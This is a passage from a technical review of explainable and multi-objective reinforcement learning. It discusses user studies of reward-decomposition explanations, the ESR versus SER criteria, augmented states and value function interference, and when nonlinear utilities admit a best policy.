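The explanations didn't reliably help people predict what the agent would do next, and accuracy didn't improve over the 14 decisions. At three decisions, the group with no explanations did best and the group with both did worst. One student with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the group without explanations already predicted correctly.

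Reward bars seemed most useful where the agent's strategy was strange. The agent ignored enemy tanks that threatened its friends unless a tank was the only enemy left. At the hardest decision involving this strategy, only 19 students predicted correctly, and 68% of them had seen reward bars. None of the agent's six reward components was about enemy tanks, so the bars may have shown students that the agent had little to gain from destroying one. But at another decision, every student who had seen only reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these students needed saliency maps to learn how much the agent attended to its own health.

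### Can people tell what an agent prefers?

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues asked people an easier question: which of two rewards influences an agent more. They recruited 164 people online for each of two experiments and kept 127 in the first and 159 in the second after checking attention and completion times.

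The first experiment used four simulated cars on a highway, with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-most lane. The second used three agents that played Pac-Man with different weights on pills, power pills, blue ghosts and dying. Half of the participants saw moments from each agent's play chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks out states where the choice of action matters most, and the other half saw randomly chosen moments. Within each half, some saw short videos and others saw still images with reward bars. Participants could answer that the agent preferred one reward, the other, or neither.

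People who saw reward bars gave significantly more correct answers in both experiments (one-sided $p < 0.02$ on the highway and $p < 0.001$ in Pac-Man). The program that selected important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only when people saw no bars. Using both methods was no better overall than using reward bars with random moments, although the combination seemed to help when an agent's preferences were close, as with a car that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes.

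| What people saw | Success in judging this car |
|---|---|
| Videos of random moments | 18% |
| Videos of selected moments | 26% |
| Reward bars for random moments | 44% |
| Reward bars for selected moments | 55% |

Even the best explanations could fail to show people what an agent preferred. One Pac-Man agent slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills, and the four groups recognised this between 12% and 31% of the time, which is less than the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random.

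The task favored reward bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because people had to say which reward an agent valued most and the chart showed a number for each reward. In Pac-Man, the researchers had even used the same Q-values to help decide which answers were correct. Anderson and colleagues gave people the harder task of predicting new decisions, and there the benefit was much less clear. The groups that gave better answers also weren't more satisfied. In the highway environment, confidence and satisfaction were the same in all groups, and in Pac-Man people with reward bars were about as satisfied as people with videos of selected moments.

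Neither experiment shows whether splitting the value into components helped, because no group saw only each action's total value. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) included such a group. Its four groups saw the total, the reward bars, the outcomes of an alternative action, or both the bars and the outcomes. A larger study, *xSRL* (2024), showed 270 people separate values for doing a task and for the risk of breaking a safety rule. It compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of the agent's overall behavior, so it doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two values.

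### Which future do the bars describe?

A reward bar is a prediction, and its meaning depends on the bootstrapping rule behind it.

| Explanations in | Rule | What each bar predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Sarsa | the component's reward if the agent keeps exploring |
| Septon and colleagues | Local | the component's reward if the agent pursues only that component |
| *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* | Global | the component's reward under the agent's own choices |

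So neither of the two main user experiments used the rule that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend for explanations.

Reward bars correctly show how the agent arrived at a choice, because it chooses its action by adding up the values in the bars. With the local rule, though, they don't show what the agent will receive after making that choice. One bar for a highway car may assume that the car will stay in the right-most lane, while another assumes that it will keep changing lanes. So Septon and colleagues are half right to argue that the bars reflect the agent's "true decision-making policy" because the agent learns the values during training.

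This may not have hurt the participants' answers, because they had to identify the agent's preferences, and a value that assumes the agent pursues only one reward may make the size of that reward easier to see. But someone who used the same bars to predict how often the car would change lanes could make large errors.

### Explaining a robot's choice in words

*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition* covers two simulated robots, an arm that should pick up cubes in a fixed order of colors and leave bowls alone, and a drone that looks for a flat, colored place to land. The arm's reward has one component for color and one for shape. Each action is a point in the camera image, so the explanation is about which object to pick up instead of how to move a joint. Over ten runs, the arm picked correctly 91% of the time, compared with 88% for ordinary Q-learning.

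The researchers turned the RDX into sentences in two ways. One was a template with blanks for the objects and their properties. The other was to give the numbers to ChatGPT and let people ask it questions. In the published example, the arm had chosen a blue cube over a red one:

| Object | Color value | Shape value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

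ChatGPT replied that the arm preferred the blue cube because its color was a better match, although the red cube had a higher shape value. This follows from the component values, but both objects are cubes, so a listener could wrongly conclude that the red one has a better shape. The difference in shape values must come from something else, such as the exact point on the object or an error in the estimates.

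The prompt also contained arithmetic mistakes. It gave the shape difference between the two cubes as −0.279 instead of −0.229, and the shape difference between the chosen point and a point on another blue cube as −0.09 instead of +0.09. The published answers read smoothly despite these mistakes. A language model makes the bars easier to read, but readers can't tell from a fluent answer whether the numbers behind it are right.

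These experiments had no human participants, so they don't show whether the sentences help anyone. The researchers infer from the success rates that the explanations are reliable "to a certain extent". A high success rate is evidence that the total values are accurate, but the component values can still be wrong if their errors cancel.

### Wrong predictions, arbitrary parts and missing causes

Reward bars show the agent's predictions, which can be wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that people who treat these values as facts in real decisions may draw wrong conclusions. Defenders reply that a false belief can still be the real reason for a choice. If the agent avoids an action because it wrongly expects a crash, an accurate forecast would hide the cause. Because the bars show the agent's false beliefs, they revealed the positive values for penalties and the paranoid tank.

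The reply is strongest for agents that choose directly by comparing Q-values. In an actor-critic agent, the actor may not yet reflect the critic's current values, so those values may not explain its action. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the link between the critic's values and the agent's actions is even weaker when an algorithm trains the policy on observed returns. Engineers can check predictions for chosen actions by recording the rewards the agent receives, as they did for the landing reward. To check predictions for a rejected action, they have to make the agent take it and then let the agent continue as usual, which is easy in a simulator but may be dangerous on a road.

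The explanation also depends on how the designer divided the reward. Suppose the car's designer had split the goal component into two equal parts, for reaching the right district and reaching the right address, each with a difference of +1.5. The car's total values and its decision would stay the same. But the two largest positive differences would now add up to 3.5, less than the disadvantage of 3.7, so the MSX would have to include time and both goal parts. Removing one goal part from that set leaves 3.5, which the crash difference of 3.2 no longer exceeds by itself, so fuel, which was irrelevant before the split, would become one of the critical reasons against overtaking.

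Juozapaitis and colleagues answer that many environments have a natural division into meaningful parts. That is true of Lunar Lander's fuel and crash penalties, but less obvious for its shaping rewards. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components make sense to them and dividing the reward accordingly. With either approach, the explanations still depend on the division, though an RDX is affected less than an MSX because the bars for the two goal parts still add up to the original bar.

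A third limitation is that a bar shows a component's value but not the reason for it. The car's +3 for the goal could mean that the lorry is about to block an exit, or that the network has learned something false about lorries. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accepts that reward-based explanations may help laypeople but says that people need further explanatory steps before they can act on them. This is too pessimistic about engineers, since component values led MacGlashan and colleagues to make three repairs. But each repair also required knowledge of the simulator or the training process that a passenger in the car wouldn't have.

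Researchers have tried to fill the gap with more information. Anderson and colleagues made a saliency map for each reward bar to show which objects affected it. The robot researchers explained choices between objects because a single movement to the left could serve several goals. Another approach shows the agent's current subgoal. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes work by Rietz and colleagues (2023) that combines reward components with a policy organised into levels, so that people can see both the overall plan and the reasons for one action. This information can answer questions that the bars leave open, but it also gives people more to read, and the students who had both explanations were already running out of time.

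## What if the known utility is not a weighted sum?

Reward bars add up to the agent's total value because the utility is a weighted sum of the component returns, but many known utilities are not weighted sums. A delivery company may judge itself by its worst-served district, and a patient may accept side effects only up to a limit. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) describes a user who needs a minimum amount of every component. With such utilities, an agent that receives only a composite reward can no longer learn everything that an agent with the reward vector can.

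### Why step-by-step rewards fail

Suppose an agent acts for two steps. At each step it serves either the north of a city, for a reward vector of (1, 0), or the south, for (0, 1). There is no discounting, and the utility is the smaller of the two returns.

| Choices | Vector return | Utility of the return | Sum of each step's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| North twice | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
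| South twice | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

If the engineer applies the utility to each step's reward, the agent always receives min(1, 0) = 0. It is indifferent between all its options, although serving each district once is the only good one.

No other way of converting the reward vectors to scalars works either. Suppose the engineer gives a reward of $a$ for serving the north and $b$ for serving the south. The three rows then have totals of $2a$, $a + b$ and $2b$. The middle total is the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both, which also rules out every set of weights.

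Weighted sums also miss good policies in larger problems. In one standard test, a submarine trades off the value of the treasure it finds against the time it takes. Ten policies are efficient, meaning that no other policy improves one component without worsening the other. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) points out that only four of the ten are optimal for some choice of weights.

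The general reason is that the utility of a sum is not the sum of the utilities. Ordinary agents can ignore the past because the rewards they have already received add the same amount to every option. Write $R^-$ for the rewards so far and $R^+$ for those still to come. With a nonlinear utility, in general,

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[u(R^- + R^+)\big] \;\ne\; u(R^-) + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[u(R^+)\big]$$

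so the Bellman equation, which looks only at future rewards, no longer finds the best action.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) illustrates this with a cook who has to prepare grilled fish. At the river, each attempt catches a fish with probability 0.1. In the woods, each attempt yields a piece of wood with probability 0.9. Moving between the two takes one step. Grilling one fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is the smaller of the number of fish and half the number of pieces of wood, rounded down. If the cook is at the river with five steps left and no wood, the expected number of grilled fish is as follows.

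| Fish caught so far | Go to the woods now | Try for one more fish first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The cook is in the same place with the same time left in both rows, but the best action is different. An agent that knows only its location and the time left can't choose correctly.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends applying a nonlinear utility to each step when the combination of rewards at a single moment matters. A car that is both fast and close to a cyclist is in danger at that moment, and driving slowly later doesn't make up for it. In such cases, the engineer can calculate a scalar reward from the vector at each step, and the agent needs no special method. The difficulty arises only when the utility depends on totals over time.

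*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a nonlinear utility also removes the additivity that Russell and Zimdars' method requires.

### Does the utility apply before or after averaging?

When outcomes are random, the engineer has to decide whether to apply the utility to each episode or to the average over episodes. The expected scalarised return (ESR) applies the utility to each episode's return and then averages. The scalarised expected return (SER) averages the returns first and applies the utility to the result:

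$$\text{ESR: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big] \qquad\qquad \text{SER: } \max_\pi u\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{G}]\big)$$

Suppose a policy's return is (2, 0) or (0, 2), depending on a coin flip, and the utility is again the smaller component. Every episode has a utility of 0, so the ESR is 0. The average return is (1, 1), so the SER is 1.

With a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree. They also agree if nothing is random, because every episode's return then equals the average. SER is at least as high as ESR for a concave utility, such as the minimum or any utility with diminishing returns, and at most as high for a convex one.

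ESR suits a user who experiences only one episode, such as a patient who receives a treatment once and doesn't benefit from other patients having fewer side effects. When the user cares about average results over many episodes, SER is a better fit. Examples are a mining company that wants certain amounts of each mineral and a logistics company concerned with fuel use and delivery time.

The choice between ESR and SER depends on whether a good episode can compensate for a bad one, not on how many times the task is repeated. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé use a daily commute as an example for ESR, because comfortable days don't necessarily make up for terrible ones. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, uses the same example for SER, because the commuter wants to minimise average travel time. Both can be right about different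 commuters. But a commuter who cares only about average travel time has an ordinary single-reward problem, so the example gives little reason to use SER. An engineer who has written down a utility function but not decided whether good episodes can compensate for bad ones does not yet have a fully known utility.

### Adding past rewards to the state

For ESR there is a standard repair, which turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward:

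1. The agent keeps a running total of the discounted reward vectors it has received in the current episode.
2. This total becomes part of the state. The combination is called an augmented state.
3. The agent receives a reward of 0 at every step except the last, when it receives the utility of the final total. The agent does not discount this payment again.

The only nonzero reward in an episode is $u(\mathbf{G})$, so the expected return of the new problem is the ESR of the old one. The new problem is also Markov, because the next total depends only on the current total and the new reward vector. Q-learning and its convergence proof therefore apply as usual. In the example with two districts, the agent learns these values for its second step:

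| Total so far | Serve the north | Serve the south |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | min(2, 0) = 0 | min(1, 1) = 1 |
| (0, 1) | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(0, 2) = 0 |

A policy may need to depend on past rewards, an idea Hayes and colleagues trace to a 1982 result by White. When rewards are discounted, the state must also include the time step. An agent can reach the same place with the same total reward after 3 steps or after 10, but future rewards count for less after 10, which can change the best action. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues suggest adding $\gamma^t$ to the state instead of the step number, because it always lies between 0 and 1.

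Adding the running reward totals to the state makes the state space much larger. If two components can each give a reward of 0 or 1 at every step, there are $101^2$, or about 10,000, possible combinations of totals after 100 steps. With six components there are about $10^{12}$. With discounting, almost every sequence of rewards can produce a different total.

The reward also becomes sparse, since the agent learns nothing about its success until the episode ends. One remedy is to reward the agent at each step with the change in utility, $u(\text{new total}) - u(\text{old total})$. The intermediate terms cancel, so these rewards add up to $u(\mathbf{G}) - u(\mathbf{0})$ and the best policy stays the same. The cook would then get a reward as soon as there was enough wood for another fish. According to Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, Cai and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023.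 It lets a conventional algorithm learn the ESR directly, but the agent no longer learns the component values that might explain its decisions.

Under ESR with a nonlinear utility, the agent, or the program that calculates its rewards, must observe the reward vector to update the running total. But the agent only has to learn one value for each action, the expected utility. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* says that nonlinear utilities require strictly multi-objective methods, which is therefore only half true for ESR. A nonlinear utility is a reason to keep the reward components separate, but not by itself a reason to learn their values separately.

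### Why the repair does not solve SER

Giving the agent the utility as a reward at the end of each episode can't produce an SER-optimal policy, because SER defines no utility for a single episode. Suppose each episode starts with a coin flip. On heads, the agent gets (2, 0) and the episode ends. On tails, the agent chooses between (1, 1) and (0, 2).

| Choice on tails | Average return | SER | ESR |
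|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Under SER the agent should choose (0, 2) on tails, to balance the (2, 0) it gets on heads. If heads gave (0, 2) instead, the agent should choose (1, 1) on tails. The right choice on tails therefore depends on the reward for heads, which did not occur in that episode and so is missing from any record of the episode's rewards.

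Component values are useful in this case because, under SER, the utility of a policy is $u(V_1, \dots, V_n)$, where $V_i$ is the value of component $i$ at the start. A critic with one output per component estimates these values. If $u$ is smooth, its partial derivatives at the current values measure how fast the utility rises with each component, so the agent can use them as temporary weights. For $u = \sqrt{V_1} + \sqrt{V_2}$ and current values of (4, 1), the weights are 0.25 and 0.5. The agent improves its policy slightly under those weights, then estimates the new values and recalculates the weights.

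The minimum has no single slope where the components are equal, which is often where the best policy lies. Suppose an agent makes one choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under SER, the best policy tosses a coin, for an average of (0.5, 0.5) and a utility of 0.5. With equal weights, every policy has the same total, so a learner with those weights has no reason to prefer the coin toss. With any other weights, it prefers to make the same choice every time, which has a utility of 0. The weights can still tell us the best possible utility, because

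$$\max_\pi \min_i V_i^\pi = \min_{w} \max_\pi \sum_i w_i V_i^\pi$$

where the weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. In the example, the best weighted total is the larger of $w_1$ and $1 - w_1$, which is lowest at 0.5. The agent must then still find the right mixture among the policies that tie at those weights. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a value-based method that maximises the smallest expected return directly. *AETDICE* (2026), which concerns learning from recorded data, also stresses that ESR and SER lead to policies with fundamentally different structures.

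### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards once it has finished learning, because its policy only takes the observed state as input. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent with an augmented state needs the reward signal for as long as it operates, because its policy also takes the total of past rewards as input.

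In one of their examples, the first step pays (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. At the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards, and the utility is again the smaller of the two components' totals. An agent that knows what it received first always chooses the other reward and gets a utility of 4. An agent without this information chooses the same reward again half the time and gets 0, so its average utility is 2.

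This causes no trouble in a video game or in online trading, where the program that calculated rewards in training is still available after deployment, but it can be a serious obstacle for robots. Vamplew and Foale mention robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids while thermal cameras, motion capture or accelerometers measured their success. A robot with a weighted-sum utility doesn't need this equipment after training, but one with an augmented state does. If a reward sensor fails, the augmented-state robot's policy loses an input even though its other sensors still work.

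The policy doesn't need the total as an input if the environment is deterministic or if the only rewards come at the end, because the total is then the same every time the agent reaches a given state. The agent could also replace the missing signal with a reward model, a network that learns during training to predict the reward vector from each state, action and next state.

A reward model works well if those three things determine the reward. In the example they don't, so the model predicts the average, (2, 2), for the first step. Vamplew and Foale add a second route to the example, which always gives a total of (3, 3).

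| Rewards in training | Rewards after deployment | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 4 |
| True | Modelled | 2 |
| Modelled | Modelled | 3 |

An agent trained on true rewards takes the first route and then can't tell which reward it is missing, while one trained on the model's predictions takes the safe second route. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training on the model's predictions if the true rewards won't be available later.

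This advice can go wrong because the model's predictions leave out risk. Suppose one action gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and ends the episode, and another gives a certain (1, 1). The model predicts (2, 2) for the first action, so the agent values it at 2 and prefers it, even though its true ESR is 0 and the safe action's is 1. A better design would calculate each training episode's utility from the true rewards and give the policy only the modelled total as input. Vamplew and Foale hint at this design when they compare the problem to research on agents that have extra information during training.

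### Policy gradient for ESR

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy directly, without first estimating the value of each action. The agent plays an episode and then raises the probability of the actions it took, in proportion to the return. Because these methods use complete returns, they don't rely on the Bellman equation, which makes them a natural starting point for ESR.

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé call their version Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG). It minimises

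$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t u\big(R_t^- + R_t^+\big)\,\log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t, R_t^-, t\big)$$

where $R_t^-$ is the total before step $t$ and $R_t^+$ the total from step $t$ on. Past rewards appear in two places. They are inside the utility, and the policy sees them as an input. The two totals always add up to the episode's return, so every action in an episode gets the same credit. EUPG is thus the ordinary policy gradient applied to the augmented problem with a single payment at the end. It inherits the drawback that one lucky outcome reinforces every action in the episode, including bad ones.

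The researchers compared EUPG with versions that left out past rewards in one or both places. They used the fishing task and a random problem with 100 states, 8 actions and 4 components, where the utility was $v_1 + v_2^2 + v_3^2 + 0.1 v_4$. They averaged the results over 16 runs.

| Utility covers | Policy sees past rewards | Fishing | Random problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole return | yes (EUPG) | best in the end | good, slightly slower to learn |
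| Whole return | no | much worse | about as good in the end |
| Future only | yes | faster at first, then levelled off | clearly worse |
| Future only | no | much worse | clearly worse |

Each task shows the importance of one ingredient. In the fishing task, the policy must depend on how many fish the agent has. In the random problem, the states mix so thoroughly that this information hardly matters, but the utility must cover the whole return. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé conclude that both ingredients are necessary, which is fair if an engineer doesn't know in advance which kind of task the agent will face. The comparison covers only versions of the same algorithm on two small problems, so it doesn't show whether EUPG learns faster than, for example, Q-learning on the augmented state.

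### Value function interference

Many multi-objective agents keep a vector of expected future rewards, with one entry per component. To choose an action, they add the rewards received so far to this vector, apply $u$ to the sum and take the action with the highest result. This is global bootstrapping with a nonlinear utility in place of the weighted sum. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues describe two problems with it.

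They call the first problem value function interference. An expected vector averages different outcomes, and its utility can differ from the utility of each of them. Suppose the utility is twice the first component minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and the other always gives (8, −3, −3).

| Action | Expected vector | Utility of the expected vector | Expected utility |
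|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (7, −3, −3) | 5 | 9 |
| Certain | (8, −3, −3) | 7 | 7 |

Under ESR the random action is better, but the agent values it at 5 and the certain action at 7, so it takes the certain one. Adding past rewards to the state doesn't help, because the randomness is in future rewards. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of settings. With learning rates up to 0.7, all but one of the trials ended with the wrong action. Only very high learning rates worked, probably because the estimate then stays close to the latest outcome instead of the average. Such high rates are unlikely to work in larger random problems.

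Interference can also occur in a deterministic environment. In a second example, the agent first chooses between two states. In state B, it chooses between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), each with a utility of 9. In state C, the best option is (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. The agent should go to B, but Q-learning usually breaks the tie between B's two options at random. The value of going to B then drifts towards the average of the two vectors, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so the agent goes to C.

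With a weighted sum, ties don't cause this trouble, because averaging two options with the same weighted total gives that same total. Suppose the estimate for B is a fraction $x$ of the way from one vector to the other. Its nonlinear utility is then $16x^2 - 16x + 9$, which is higher than 7 only if $x$ is below 0.15 or above 0.85. So the agent makes the right choice only if it has taken the same option in B nearly every time.

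Always breaking ties in favor of the first action reduced the number of trials with the wrong result by 1,493, nearly 30% of all trials. Always favoring the second action reduced it by 1,385, so very little of the gain came from the rule happening to favor the right action. Some settings still failed in every trial. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues suspect that the agent's choice of best option changes during learning, which mixes the vectors in the same way. When they tested this by lowering the first component of one of the tied options by as little as 0.0001, nearly all trials succeeded, presumably because the agent settled on one option sooner. Deep Q-networks change their preferred actions very often during training, so they may be especially vulnerable, but the experiments used only small tables.

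### Small overestimates, large mistakes

The second problem is overestimation. Overestimating every action's value by the same amount doesn't change which action is chosen under a weighted sum, but it can under a nonlinear utility.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues tested this on the ten efficient policies of the submarine task. They added the same amount, between 0 and 5, to both components of every policy's return, and compared the choices under three utilities:

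- a weighted sum of treasure and time;
- a threshold, where treasure counts only if the trip is short enough;
- the Chebyshev distance, which looks at the component that falls furthest short of an ideal point, after weighting.

For each utility and each amount of error, they drew 1,000 random settings of the weights or the threshold. The weighted sum never led to a wrong choice. The threshold utility led to many wrong choices even with the smallest errors, and almost all its choices were wrong with the largest. The Chebyshev distance was in between.

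One policy shows why the threshold is so sensitive. It found a treasure worth 18.5 in 14 time units, but the limit was 13, so its true rank was eighth out of ten. When the researchers added 2.5 to every estimate, the trip seemed to take 11.5 units and the policy moved to first place. An agent that relied on these estimates would have broken the limit while expecting to keep it.

When the size of the error varied between policies and components, all three utilities led to mistakes, but the weighted sum still did much better than the threshold. The Chebyshev distance led to more wrong choices than the weighted sum, but for larger errors its average loss of utility was slightly lower. The researchers added all these errors by hand, without training an agent, so the test shows how much an overestimate would matter but not how large it would be in practice. An agent that learns the expected utility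 as a single number, as in the standard repair, should be less affected, because a uniform error in that number doesn't change which policy it chooses.

### Learning the distribution of returns

Interference happens because the agent stores only an average. The agent can avoid it by storing the probability of each possible return vector and applying the utility to each vector before averaging. For the random action above, this gives 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9, the correct ESR. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues recommend this approach and credit it to three groups of researchers.

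Conor Hayes and colleagues combined the idea with Monte Carlo tree search in 2021. Before each action, tree search simulates many possible futures from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. For ESR, each simulated future ends in a complete return vector, so the agent can add the rewards it has already received to this vector, apply the utility and compare actions by the results. This requires a model or simulator of the environment. Mathieu Reymond and colleagues developed an actor-critic version in 2023. The critic estimates the distribution, and the actor learns from the utility of that distribution. Röpke and colleagues studied which sets of policies are worth keeping when the utility is still unknown.

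An agent that learns return distributions has to learn the joint distribution, because a separate distribution for each component may not be enough to compute the expected utility. Suppose the utility is the minimum of two components, each worth 0 or 2 with equal probability. If they always match, the return is (0, 0) or (2, 2), and the expected minimum is 1. If they always differ, the return is (2, 0) or (0, 2), and the expected minimum is 0, even though each component has the same distribution as before. The joint distribution grows quickly with the number of components. With 11 possible values for each, two components need 121 probabilities for every state and action, and four need 14,641. An agent that learns the expected utility directly needs only one number for every state and action. Learning the joint distribution is worthwhile mainly if the utility may change later or if someone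 wants to see the possible outcomes.

### Does a best policy exist?

An ordinary problem with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every state, but with a nonlinear utility there may be no best policy. Rodriguez-Soto gives an example for SER in which the agent chooses once between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The utility is $x/2 + y$, plus a bonus of 1 if $x$ is above 0. If the agent takes the first option with probability $p$, its utility is $2 - p/2$ for any positive $p$, but only 1 if $p$ is 0. Lowering any positive $p$ to a smaller positive value raises the utility, so no $p$ is best. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024) gave an earlier example in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, using a utility that grows without limit as the two components approach each other and drops to 0 when they are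 equal.

The ESR example involves endless postponement. At every step, the agent can take (1, 0) or (0, 1000), and the discount is 0.1. The utility is the sum of the two returns if both are positive and a small negative number otherwise, so the agent must take the poor option, (1, 0), at least once.

| When the agent takes (1, 0) | Utility |
|---|---|
| First step | 112.1 |
| Second step | 1,011.2 |
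| Third step | 1,101.1 |
| Never | −0.0009 |

No best policy exists here because waiting one more step always improves the result, but waiting forever ruins it. This can't happen under ESR if episodes have a fixed maximum length and there are finitely many possible rewards, because the augmented problem then has finitely many states and a best policy exists for any utility. The SER example still has no best policy under these conditions, because the agent can choose from infinitely many probabilities even in a single step.

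Rodriguez-Soto also proves which kinds of utility are safe. The table summarises the results for policies that look only at the current state.

| Utility | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, possibly plus a constant | one policy is best from every state | the same |
| Increasing function of a weighted sum | one policy is best from every state | can fail |
| Any continuous function | each starting state has a best policy, which may need to choose at random | claimed, on an unproven assumption |
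| Any increasing function | can fail | can fail |

The second row shows that even a single reward can cause difficulties under ESR. In Rodriguez-Soto's example, the agent receives 10 and then chooses between a certain 19 and a gamble that pays 30 or 10. The utility rises slowly up to 10, steeply from 10 to 20 and moderately after that. For an agent that already has the 10, the gamble is worth 300 and the certain reward 290. For an agent that starts at the choice with nothing, the gamble is worth 155 and the certain reward 181. No policy that ignores past rewards is best in both cases. An agent with an augmented state can choose the best option in both, because it can gamble only when it already has the 10.

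The ESR claim in the third row can't hold if the comparison includes policies that remember past rewards. The minimum is continuous, but in Vamplew and Foale's example the best policy without memory earns 2 and the best one with memory earns 4. The unproven assumption is that some policy without memory can produce every possible return. In that example one can, but it can't produce the good return in every episode. Rodriguez-Soto's argument only identifies the best policy among those without memory, a weaker result. The same paper predicts that ESR algorithms will have to search for policies that depend on the past.

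Even when a best policy exists, the augmented state may be too large for an exact solution. Rounding the rewards can shrink the problem while limiting the loss in utility. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each of two reward components is between 0 and 1 at every step, and the utility is the smaller of the two totals. If the agent rounds every reward to the nearest 0.01, each total is off by at most 0.5, and so is the utility. The best policy for the rounded problem therefore has a utility at most 1 below that of the true best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rounded problem has about 100 million possible pairs of totals. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 reduces this to about a million, but raises the maximum loss to 10.

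In 2025, Peng, Tian and Fain published an algorithm for ESR with a proven approximation guarantee. Rounding arguments like the one above need a utility that changes gradually. If the utility has a sharp threshold, a tiny rounding error can move a return across it, and the bound no longer holds.
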